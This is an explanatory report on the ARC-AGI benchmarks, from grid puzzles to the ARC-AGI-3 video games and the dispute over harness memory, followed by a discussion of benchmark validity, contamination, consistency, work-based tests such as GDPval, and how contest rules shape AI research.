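In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, each example shows a mostly black grid with a few colored cells beside the same grid after a change. Every blue cell has gained four orange neighbors, above, below, left and right. Every red cell has gained four yellow neighbors at its corners. Other colored cells are unchanged. The test-taker then gets a new grid and must produce the changed version with every cell correct. Other puzzles involve completing a symmetrical pattern or moving shapes until they touch, on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells.

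*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take an average of about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle may combine several rules or require them in a particular order. More than 400 people without special training tried the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten of them attempted each puzzle, and people solved every puzzle in the set.

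Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years while they improved at almost everything else. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7% within a computing limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

ARC Prize credits the jump to written reasoning, since models without it were still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. If that is right, Chollet's puzzles revealed a real weakness that other benchmarks mostly missed, and scores rose when developers fixed it. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which weakens the evidence somewhat. But the same puzzles were available to the developers of many earlier systems, and those systems did far worse.

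ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for AI systems for less time than ARC-AGI-1. In November 2025, the best entry in ARC Prize's annual competition, which strictly limits computing power, solved 24% of the private puzzles. By the time ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, The Decoder described both earlier sets of grid puzzles as effectively saturated. ARC Prize suspected that part of the progress came from training on very similar puzzles, and it changed the format.

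### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games. In one of the public games, ls20, the player moves a block around a colored map. A symbol in a corner of the screen rotates when the block crosses a certain tile, and the block can enter the exit only when this symbol matches the one on the exit. The player has three lives. No text explains any of this, so the player has to find out which object moves, what the tile does and what counts as winning. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

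At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and chooses one action. The available actions vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes do not help. A model receives the grid as text and is told briefly that it is playing a game, that it should try to win and that it must reply with its next action.

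ARC Prize set up a game studio to build the games, and its designers found that inventing them was often harder than programming them. The games could not include letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things or conventions such as green for "go". Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the collection. To check this, the designers looked for a single program that could solve two games. If it was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, they considered the games too similar.

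They also had software press keys at random, up to a million times per game. Beyond the deliberately easy first level, a random player must not win a level more than once in 10,000 tries. (On the first level of ls20 it wins once in 355.)

The finished collection has 25 public games and 110 private ones. ARC Prize tests companies' models over the internet on half of the private games, called the semi-private set, and keeps the other half for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly rely on different rules, so a good result on the public games is a poor guide to how a model will do on the private ones.

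### Ten strangers per game

To set a human baseline, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play the games at a test center in San Francisco. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Nobody explained the games to them. Each person had one attempt per game, with a limit of 30 minutes. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. Ten people tried each game. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which players rushed through the games with little effort, and considered a game for the collection only if at least two people had completed every level.

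ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people in ten solved each one. A typical person could not necessarily solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses ARC Prize's records of play to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, using the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. Excluding players who gave up makes the baseline more demanding on late levels that only the better players reached.

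If the baseline player took *h* actions to complete a level and the AI took *a*, the AI's score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)².

If the baseline is 20 actions, an AI that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)², or 64%, and one that takes 40 actions scores 25%. Without the square, an AI that took twice as many actions as a person would still score 50%, which ARC Prize thought too generous. An AI that needs fewer actions than the baseline can score slightly above 100% on a level, but ARC Prize limits the bonus so that one lucky shortcut cannot distort the result.

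Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, and the weights add up to 15. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never completes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0)/15, or about 47%. Another rule prevents very fast play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones, so an AI that completes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

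To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the baseline on a level. A completed level therefore earns at least 4%, so a very low benchmark score means that the model completed few levels, not just that it played inefficiently.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for an hour or write thousands of words of analysis between moves without losing points. ARC Prize chose to count actions because it allows a direct comparison between people and machines, and because a player who needs few moves has also needed little information about the game and taken few risks. In terms of Chollet's formula, the score measures experience quite well but doesn't measure priors, which are addressed only by the effort to make the games unfamiliar.

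### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it, one for each harness used in testing. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results that the foundation released on December 4.

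| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, at the baseline pace, would score 6.7%. The March models scored far below that, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored just above it. Very different kinds of play could produce GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%. A model would score about that much if it completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it played almost perfectly but never completed the last level of any game.

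Smaller systems have also made progress. Competition entrants have to run everything on limited hardware without internet access. The winning ARC-AGI-3 entry scored 72.56%, and *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for an openly available model running on a single graphics card.

In the September tests, GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize had paid its human players roughly $13 per game they tried, before bonuses. A model can therefore use fewer actions than people but cost far more, though the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly.

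### The dispute over memory

The two harnesses differ in how much of a model's earlier work stays available to it. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation gets long, the adapter condenses the older part, a step called compaction, so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

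ARC Prize originally allowed only the bare setup on its official leaderboard. It defines general intelligence as the ability to handle problems a system was not specifically designed or trained for, and it did not want to measure the ingenuity of people who write software for its games. Its own trials supported this concern. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another public game, but on yet another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

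*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports a score of about 99% with two Claude models. The models wrote each game's rules as a program, tested the program against what happened in the game, and used it to plan. The score covers only the public games, and when the first model scored below 80 on a game, the researchers ran a second model and kept the better result.

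In July, OpenAI objected that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. Its engineers could not understand why the model, which had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, scored 7.8% on simple puzzles, and they found the deletions when they looked at its attempts. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans or discoveries behind them, so it had to work out the game again after each move.

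The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each frame takes at least 4,096 characters, so at most about 42 fit, and some games last for hundreds of frames. The model therefore lost both its earlier thoughts and its earlier observations.

OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning, replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, and ran the public games again. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI says that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. It argues that an evaluation without them tests the model under conditions that its users rarely meet. OpenAI has a commercial interest here, since it sells the interface that includes these settings and recommends it in the same article. But its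 argument does not depend on that interest, and neither setting gives the model any information about the games.

ARC Prize responded in September by publishing both scores and committing to do so from then on. It defends the standard harness on the grounds that every company's model gets the same simple interface, which allows like-for-like comparison, and all the information it needs to solve each game. The model only has to choose what to write down, which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to do.

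The standard harness held GPT-6 Astra back, especially when developers set the model to think less before replying. With that harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter, which let the model keep its reasoning, all six effort settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the amount of reasoning per move hardly mattered.

Oddly, Astra scored higher with reasoning turned off (35.2%) than at low effort in the standard harness. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, so this is a guess, but it fits OpenAI's complaint.

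The 62.7% therefore measures how well Astra learns a game when it must rely on notes it writes for itself. This is a real ability, and some models are evidently better at it than others, since Claude Fable 5.2 has reached 81.2% under the same conditions. The 99.9% measures how well Astra learns a game when it uses the memory software its developer designed for it. That score is the better guide to how OpenAI's product will cope with an unfamiliar task.

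The second number is also better for comparing AI with people, because the players in San Francisco remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. The comparison still isn't exact, because a model's stored reasoning can be much longer and more precise than anything a person can hold in mind, and the players had no paper to write on.

Like-for-like comparison is a good reason to keep the standard harness, but using the same interface for all models handicaps some more than others. In the December results, the Provider Adapter adds about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. A ranking based on the standard harness therefore partly reflects how each company trained its models to handle memory. Ranking models by their adapter scores would not be much use at the moment either, because the top scores are too close to 100% to separate the models.

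The dispute affects how to read the low scores from early 2026, which ARC Prize had taken as evidence that models were poor at exploring, revising their ideas and planning. Some of the difficulty evidently came from the harness, but the harness can't explain most of the later improvement, because GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol with or without preserved reasoning. Without it, Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and Astra scored 62.7%. With it, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private ones.

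### Playing with fewer moves than people

ARC Prize compared Astra's moves with the human baseline level by level, using a maximum-effort Provider Adapter run that scored 98.6%. Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, even on games that both could finish. It now says this holds for systems that search by brute force. The best language models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people.

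The notes Astra kept help explain its efficiency. In one game, it used its own shorthand to record the lengths of several colored mechanisms and the position of every control, then listed its planned moves in order. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, Astra played tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. It also wrote a tool to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize treats results from that test as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no similar tools.

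Under the rule ARC Prize announced in March, an AI beats ARC-AGI-3 if it matches or exceeds human action efficiency, averaged over all private games, the first time it sees them. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra came within a tenth of a point of full marks on the semi-private set, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored full marks. No model has done so with the standard harness. ARC Prize calls the September result a major milestone and says that, by its measure of action efficiency, Astra surpassed people.

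It is less certain that Astra also learns more efficiently than people in Chollet's sense, because his formula divides by priors as well as experience. Astra needed less experience of each game than the median successful player, but its training had probably exposed it to descriptions of thousands of video games and the programs behind them, perhaps including games much like these. Some of the human players will have played a lot of video games too, but no one has measured how much relevant prior knowledge either side had. If Astra had more, it could need fewer moves and still learn less efficiently. ARC Prize designed the private games to make such knowledge useless, and the main uncertainty about what the 99.9% means is how well it succeeded.

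ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived, and it repeated this when Astra nearly achieved one. Its reason is that the games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a fixed goal, even if the player has to discover it. Real work often lacks both predictable effects and a fixed goal. The news site EconoTimes (2026) adds that the two scores don't show whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% score and gave no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's test of office work.

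### Plans for a test of invention

ARC Prize is now working on ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organizers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger similarly describe the subject of ARC-AGI-4 as open-ended innovation. In September, ARC Prize said it was also considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement.

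The organizers argue that the best models can now work exhaustively through an open problem once someone has stated it formally. Their example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician produced with Claude in November. They think the proof involved finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring, as ARC-AGI-3 does. Many people would count that proof as an invention, so ARC Prize will need to define clearly what its new tasks require that the proof did not.

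A test of invention would also break with the principle behind the first three versions, which is that tasks should be easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will be here when nobody can create such tasks. On that view, replacing a saturated test with a new one does not change the standard for AGI, because being able to make the new test is evidence that a gap remains. But inventing something is not easy for ordinary people, so while ten members of the public in a 90-minute session could supply a baseline for a maze game, they probably could not supply one for having an original idea.

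Scoring would also be harder, because there is no answer key for an idea that nobody has had, whereas software can check immediately whether a player has completed a level. One solution would be to set tasks where a new idea leads to a result that a computer can check, as Epoch AI does with unsolved mathematical problems. ARC Prize would then have to find many such tasks that need no mathematical training and that a model could not solve by trying known methods until one worked.

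## What a high score does and does not show

GPT-6.2 Astra scored full marks on ARC-AGI-3, but it is still unclear whether it learns unfamiliar tasks as well as people do. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. General intelligence is another, so researchers have to infer it from test results.

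Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of the questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. Concluding that the model is generally intelligent requires several more assumptions, and each could be false even if the earlier ones were true. The model would have to do as well on other problems of the same kind, and do so dependably. The problems would have to measure mathematical reasoning, not just reading or memory. That reasoning would have to help with work people need done, and the model would have to be about as good at everything else.

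### From test items to similar items

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. In 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A model that got all the physics right would therefore score about 84% on these questions. A much higher score would be suspicious, because the model would have to reproduce the mistakes in the key. (The reviewers picked text-only questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the error rate for the whole exam may be different.)

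A test's questions may also be a poor sample of the kind of problem they represent. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can solve the same problems with larger numbers.

A more common worry is contamination, where test items appear in the training data and the model may remember the answers. Developers can search their training data for the items, but outsiders usually can't, and a simple search will miss translations and paraphrases. Test designers can put a canary string, a long and unique code, in every file that contains the test. Developers can then filter out those files, and a model that can complete the code has almost certainly trained on one of them. This doesn't catch copies posted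 without the code.

Another check is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Suppose a model gets 90% on 1,000 published questions and 84% on 1,000 new ones. Luck would typically produce a gap of about 1.5 points, so a six-point gap needs another explanation. The new questions might be harder. To find out, researchers can test an older model, trained before either set existed. If its score also drops by six points, the new questions are harder, but if it does equally well on both sets, contamination is the more likely cause. When researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, scores dropped significantly, and Bean and colleagues consider contamination the likely reason.

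Keeping the test items secret prevents a model from memorizing them, but it can still be trained on similar ones. ARC Prize (2025) found evidence of this while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on its grid puzzles. The model received each puzzle as rows of digits, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colors. Yet its written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colors ARC Prize uses for those digits when it shows the puzzles to people. The model had therefore probably learned these pairings from ARC puzzles in its training data.

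ARC Prize concluded that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material. It couldn't tell whether Google had done this on purpose or how much it had helped. The official puzzles were private, so the reasoning trace is evidence that the model knew the format, not that it had memorized the answers. These invented scores show how testers could tell the two apart:

| What the model has done | Published items | Hidden items, same format | Same ability, new format |
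|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized the answers | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| Practiced the format | 95% | 94% | 60% |
| Acquired the ability | 95% | 94% | 93% |

Testing a model on held-out questions can reveal whether it memorized the answers, but only a new format can reveal whether it practiced on similar puzzles. Such practice is legitimate, and the model really can solve that kind of puzzle, but its high score doesn't show that it will do equally well on other kinds.

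Scores on a new format are hard to interpret, though, because the difficulty usually changes too. In March 2026, models that had nearly saturated the grid puzzles scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The games also required exploration, and the harness limited the models' performance, so the drop may not belong in the middle row of the table, where it seems to fit.

### From one good answer to consistent ones

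A model that can answer a question may not answer it correctly every time. On Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of 544 easy questions, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently.

Both figures come from the same six replies to each question. The single-try figure is the share of replies that were correct. For the consistency figure, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all four variants of a question right four times each, which takes 16 correct replies in a row. They then averaged these estimates over the 136 families of variants.

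If a model had a 97% chance of getting each reply right, independently of the others, it would get 16 in a row right about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher, at 86%, because the mistakes cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

GPT-6.2 Astra almost always fails about 11 of the 544 questions and almost always solves the rest. Giving it four tries at each question and counting any success raises its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Asking it the same question again would therefore rarely reveal a mistake. The 11 questions are spread over many families, which lowers its consistency score.

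Kelly and colleagues conclude that the top models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they got at least one reply right in nearly every family. That is a very low standard. A model that always misread one neon sign but always read three similar ones correctly would meet it, and it isn't obvious whether such a model can read neon signs.

Nobody has measured how consistent people are, so there is no human baseline for judging whether a consistency score of 86% is poor. If their mistakes were independent, the human testers, who were 90.8% accurate, would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since a person who has solved a question once will usually solve it again.

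Published scores also tend to come from the most expensive settings. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra still got 94.9% on single tries, but its consistency score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. Someone who uses the cheaper setting gets a less dependable model than the published score suggests.

### From a test to the ability it is named after

GSM8K's creators presented it as a way to study informal reasoning. But its problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model could reason well and still fail by misreading a problem or miscalculating. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but find it less clear what the scores show about logical reasoning in general.

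Psychologists have several ways to check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They can check whether its items cover all the important parts of the ability, and whether its scores predict later performance outside the test. Researchers can also compare it with other tests. If GSM8K measures mathematical reasoning, models that do well on it should also do well on other tests of mathematical reasoning (convergent validity). Its scores should correlate less with scores on tests of something else, such as general knowledge (discriminant validity).

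Discriminant validity is hard to show for language models. Since larger and newer models tend to be better at almost everything, a strong correlation with other reasoning tests is weak evidence that a test measures reasoning.

Many benchmark designers give no evidence that their test measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024, and only 53% of the papers offered such evidence. About 78% defined the ability being tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested. In 27%, the designers had chosen at least some items because they were easy to get. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

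These figures show how well designers justified their benchmarks, and a benchmark with no stated justification may still be good. The reviewers also had to use judgment, and they agreed only moderately on a sample of 46 papers that two people reviewed. The review covers conference papers, so it misses many tests that companies published themselves. It also misses everything from the past two years.

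A high score on hard tasks also does not show that a model can do easy ones. That inference is common and works fairly well for people, but models find different things hard. On the candidate questions for Humanity's First Exam, people did worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76% correct) and best on reading images (84%). The order was reversed for models. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so categories easier for people tended to be harder for models. Every question was chosen because some model got it wrong, which may exaggerate the pattern.

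*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger gap with 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops or connected shapes. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved nine problems, and Claude Fable 5, which had excellent reasoning and coding scores at the time, solved three. Newer models may well do better, but Fable's other scores in July gave little reason to expect such a low result.

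### From tests to paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index avoid part of this problem because they test work directly. The table draws on *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), and later results from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) and the Center for AI Safety.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
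|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them, based on their own work | Mostly past projects that freelancers sold to the researchers |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, videos, 3D models and audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Graders | Experts in the occupation | Three trained evaluators, by majority vote |
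| Human comparison | An expert's work, unlabeled | The freelancer's work, used as a reference |
| A model succeeds if | Graders prefer its work or call it a tie | A reasonable client would accept it as at least as good |
| Best score at launch, 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Best score, July 2026 | – | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

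*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gives Fable's result as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Some of the improvement since February comes from better harnesses.

Remote Labor Index projects take people about four times as long, but length doesn't seem to be why they are hard for AI. Within the index, models did no worse on long projects than on short ones. The Center for AI Safety therefore rejects using time horizons for this kind of work, although they suit programming. The models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The kind of work probably explains more of the gap between 74% and 4% than its length does.

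Grading is difficult on both tests. On GDPval, two experts agreed on which piece of work was better only 71% of the time. The Remote Labor Index reports 94% agreement, but agreement was easy to reach because almost all the AI work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI work improves.

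Replacing the human graders with a model inflated the scores. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated grader until it matched human verdicts on older models, then tried it on newer ones. The automated grader passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. One architecture project shows how such a mistake can happen. GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and delivered an attractive picture from an image generator along with a malformed 3D model. A grader could notice the problem only by opening the 3D file in the right software and looking around, which models still do poorly.

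Even perfect scores on these tests would not mean that AI could do whole jobs. In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a possible client. The model gets the client's request and a price list. A real account manager may first have to find out what the client needs, notice that the price list is out of date and get a discount approved. If the client later complains, someone has to remember what the company promised.

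Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks exclude work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or conversations with other people. Each task comes with everything needed to do it, and the model gets one attempt, with no chance to ask questions. When they gave a model less context, its results got worse. The Remote Labor Index also excludes tutoring, teamwork and anything else that involves talking to a client.

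Suppose tasks like the quote take up 40% of the account manager's week. If AI did all of them perfectly, the other 60% would remain, and someone would have to explain each task to the AI and check the result. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly to change office work roughly as coding agents have changed programming. Programmers now spend less time writing code and more time delegating work and checking it, but the profession still exists.

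A third test, APEX-Agents, gives some idea of how much a messy setting matters. Its tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and the model has to find what it needs among files from unrelated projects. People need only about two hours for one of these tasks, but the best model in February scored 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval's seven-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because the designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

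### From many abilities to general ability

In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its language model had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no benchmark can support such a claim. They compare general benchmarks to a children's-book museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. One room has carrots, another has things that hang on walls, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

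Their main evidence is how designers chose the tasks. For GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, the designers asked colleagues for ideas and chose among the 30 proposals partly on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. Every task was in English, and none systematically tested skills such as understanding what a speaker implies. ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, was supposed to cover the whole world of objects, but 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

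Nobody has a list of all intellectual tasks, so no one can draw a random sample of them or calculate how far a test score is likely to be off. Adding more tasks to the test doesn't solve this. By contrast, a poll of 1,000 people can estimate the opinions of a whole country because the pollster knows who lives there and can choose people at random.

Raji and colleagues wrote about much weaker models, and they examined claims about general vision and language ability rather than AGI. Their objection to treating any one benchmark as a definition of general ability still holds, but it is less persuasive as a reason to ignore the results of many different tests. A model that does well on fifty unrelated tests will probably do well on the next one, though nobody can say exactly how probable that is.

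Greg Burnham is more optimistic on Epoch AI's podcast. He says a model that does well on a benchmark will also do well on similar tasks, unless someone has cheated. A model that scores well on GPQA Diamond can answer other self-contained science questions at graduate level. People are mistaken when they treat the score as evidence that the model can do a scientist's job, which the benchmark doesn't test. Burnham adds that coding agents are useful well beyond the tasks in public benchmarks, though this may be because companies train them on many more tasks than outsiders see.

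Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski agrees that the narrow claim about tasks similar to those in the test is safe, but asks what counts as similar. In 2020, he would have expected a model that could answer half of GPQA's questions to affect the economy much more than it did. He suspects that real work has some complexity that is hard to capture in any benchmark. Both can be right, because Adamczewski's doubts are about the effects people hoped to predict from the test, which Burnham's claim doesn't cover.

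The strongest evidence that high scores reflect real ability comes from outside the tests. In 2026, AI helped produce computer-verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Models could not have memorized these results, because they didn't exist yet, and practice on a test format could not explain them, so models must be good at more than exams.

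Both results are weaker evidence that the ability is broad, because they are in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Successes also attract more attention than failed attempts, so a list of problems chosen in advance gives a more sober picture. Most of the Erdős problems on Epoch AI's list, for example, were still unsolved in late October.

Burnham suggests looking for breadth more directly by keeping two unrelated benchmarks hidden, such as one of routine office work and one of new video games, and checking whether scores on both rise together. If they did, models would probably be gaining something more general than skill at either task. Even then, he points out, a company might by chance have bought training material that closely resembles one of the hidden tests.

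## How test design sets research goals

A published test changes the systems it measures. Companies buy training material that resembles the test because high scores bring them customers, investors and attention. The test also gives researchers a shared task and a score, so they can compare methods on a leaderboard. The leading method attracts attention and money, and other teams copy it and tune it to the score. Once scores get close to the maximum, somebody publishes a harder test. ARC Prize relies on this feedback loop and revises its test as models improve.

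### The ImageNet contest

The best-known case is the ImageNet contest, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million labeled photographs, and the programs then sorted new photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. The best program of 2011 was wrong about 26% of the time. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a large neural network trained on two gaming graphics cards and cut the error rate to about 15%. Google bought their three-person company the next year. By 2014 almost all the leading teams used the same kind of network, and in 2015 the winning program's error rate was below 4%.

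Convolutional neural networks had existed for decades, but they need a great many labeled examples, and photograph collections before ImageNet were much smaller. If the ImageNet contest had used only ten thousand photographs, the hand-designed methods that won in 2010 and 2011 would probably have kept winning, and researchers would have had less reason to switch to neural networks.

### What the ARC Prize rules rewarded

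The ARC Prize competitions show how rules favor particular methods. A program that tried huge numbers of combinations of simple operations won the first contest on François Chollet's grid puzzles, in 2020, by solving 20% of the hidden puzzles. By the end of 2023 the best score was only 33%. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) blame the slow progress on a field that was making models bigger without making them more adaptable, and on large companies that had mostly stopped publishing their research. In June 2024 they offered $600,000 to the first team to solve 85% of the hidden puzzles, plus smaller prizes for the top scores and the best papers.

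Entries had 12 hours on a single graphics card to solve 100 puzzles, or about seven minutes per puzzle. They had no internet access, so entrants could not use commercial models such as GPT-4o, which run on the companies' servers. Entrants had to publish their code to win a prize.

Each puzzle has its own rule, so a model that stopped learning before it saw the puzzle is at a disadvantage. The best entries of 2024 therefore used test-time training, which keeps training the model during the test. The software takes the few solved examples that come with a puzzle and makes many more, for example by rotating the grids or swapping their colors. It adjusts the model slightly on these examples, then has it predict the missing grid. For the next puzzle, it can start again from the original model. The winning team, the ARChitects, also favored answers that stayed the same when the software altered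 the puzzle in these ways, and scored 53.5%. According to Chollet and colleagues, no system in which a language model predicted the grid directly had passed 11% without test-time training.

MindsAI had used this technique since 2023 and scored higher, at 55.5%, but it kept its code private and gave up the prize. Under the publication rule, other teams earned prize money for releasing methods that anyone could build on. NVARC, which won in 2025, started from the ARChitects' code. In 2026 Case and Danger combined NVARC's published system with their own solver.

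A second leaderboard in 2024 allowed internet access and about 1,000 times as much computing power. Its best score was 53.6%, almost the same as the winner's. Chollet and colleagues saw this as a sign that better methods could make up for having much less computing power, though the two leaderboards used different puzzles.

Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the hidden puzzles in the first ARC-AGI test by brute force, so about half the puzzles required little of the adaptability that Chollet wanted to measure. ARC-AGI-2 introduced more complex puzzles, and the winning score dropped to 24.03% in 2025.

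That year, the first prize for a paper was $50,000, twice the prize for the top score, and the papers took a different approach from the highest-scoring entries. NVIDIA, whose researchers made up the NVARC team, describes the top-scoring entry as a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The first-prize paper described the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million. It keeps a draft answer and working notes, and revises both up to 16 times. It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2.

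CompressARC, whose paper won third prize, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It isn't trained before the test. For each puzzle, it starts with random parameters and spends about 20 minutes looking for the most compact description of that puzzle. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 4% of ARC-AGI-2, so it would not have won a prize on score alone.

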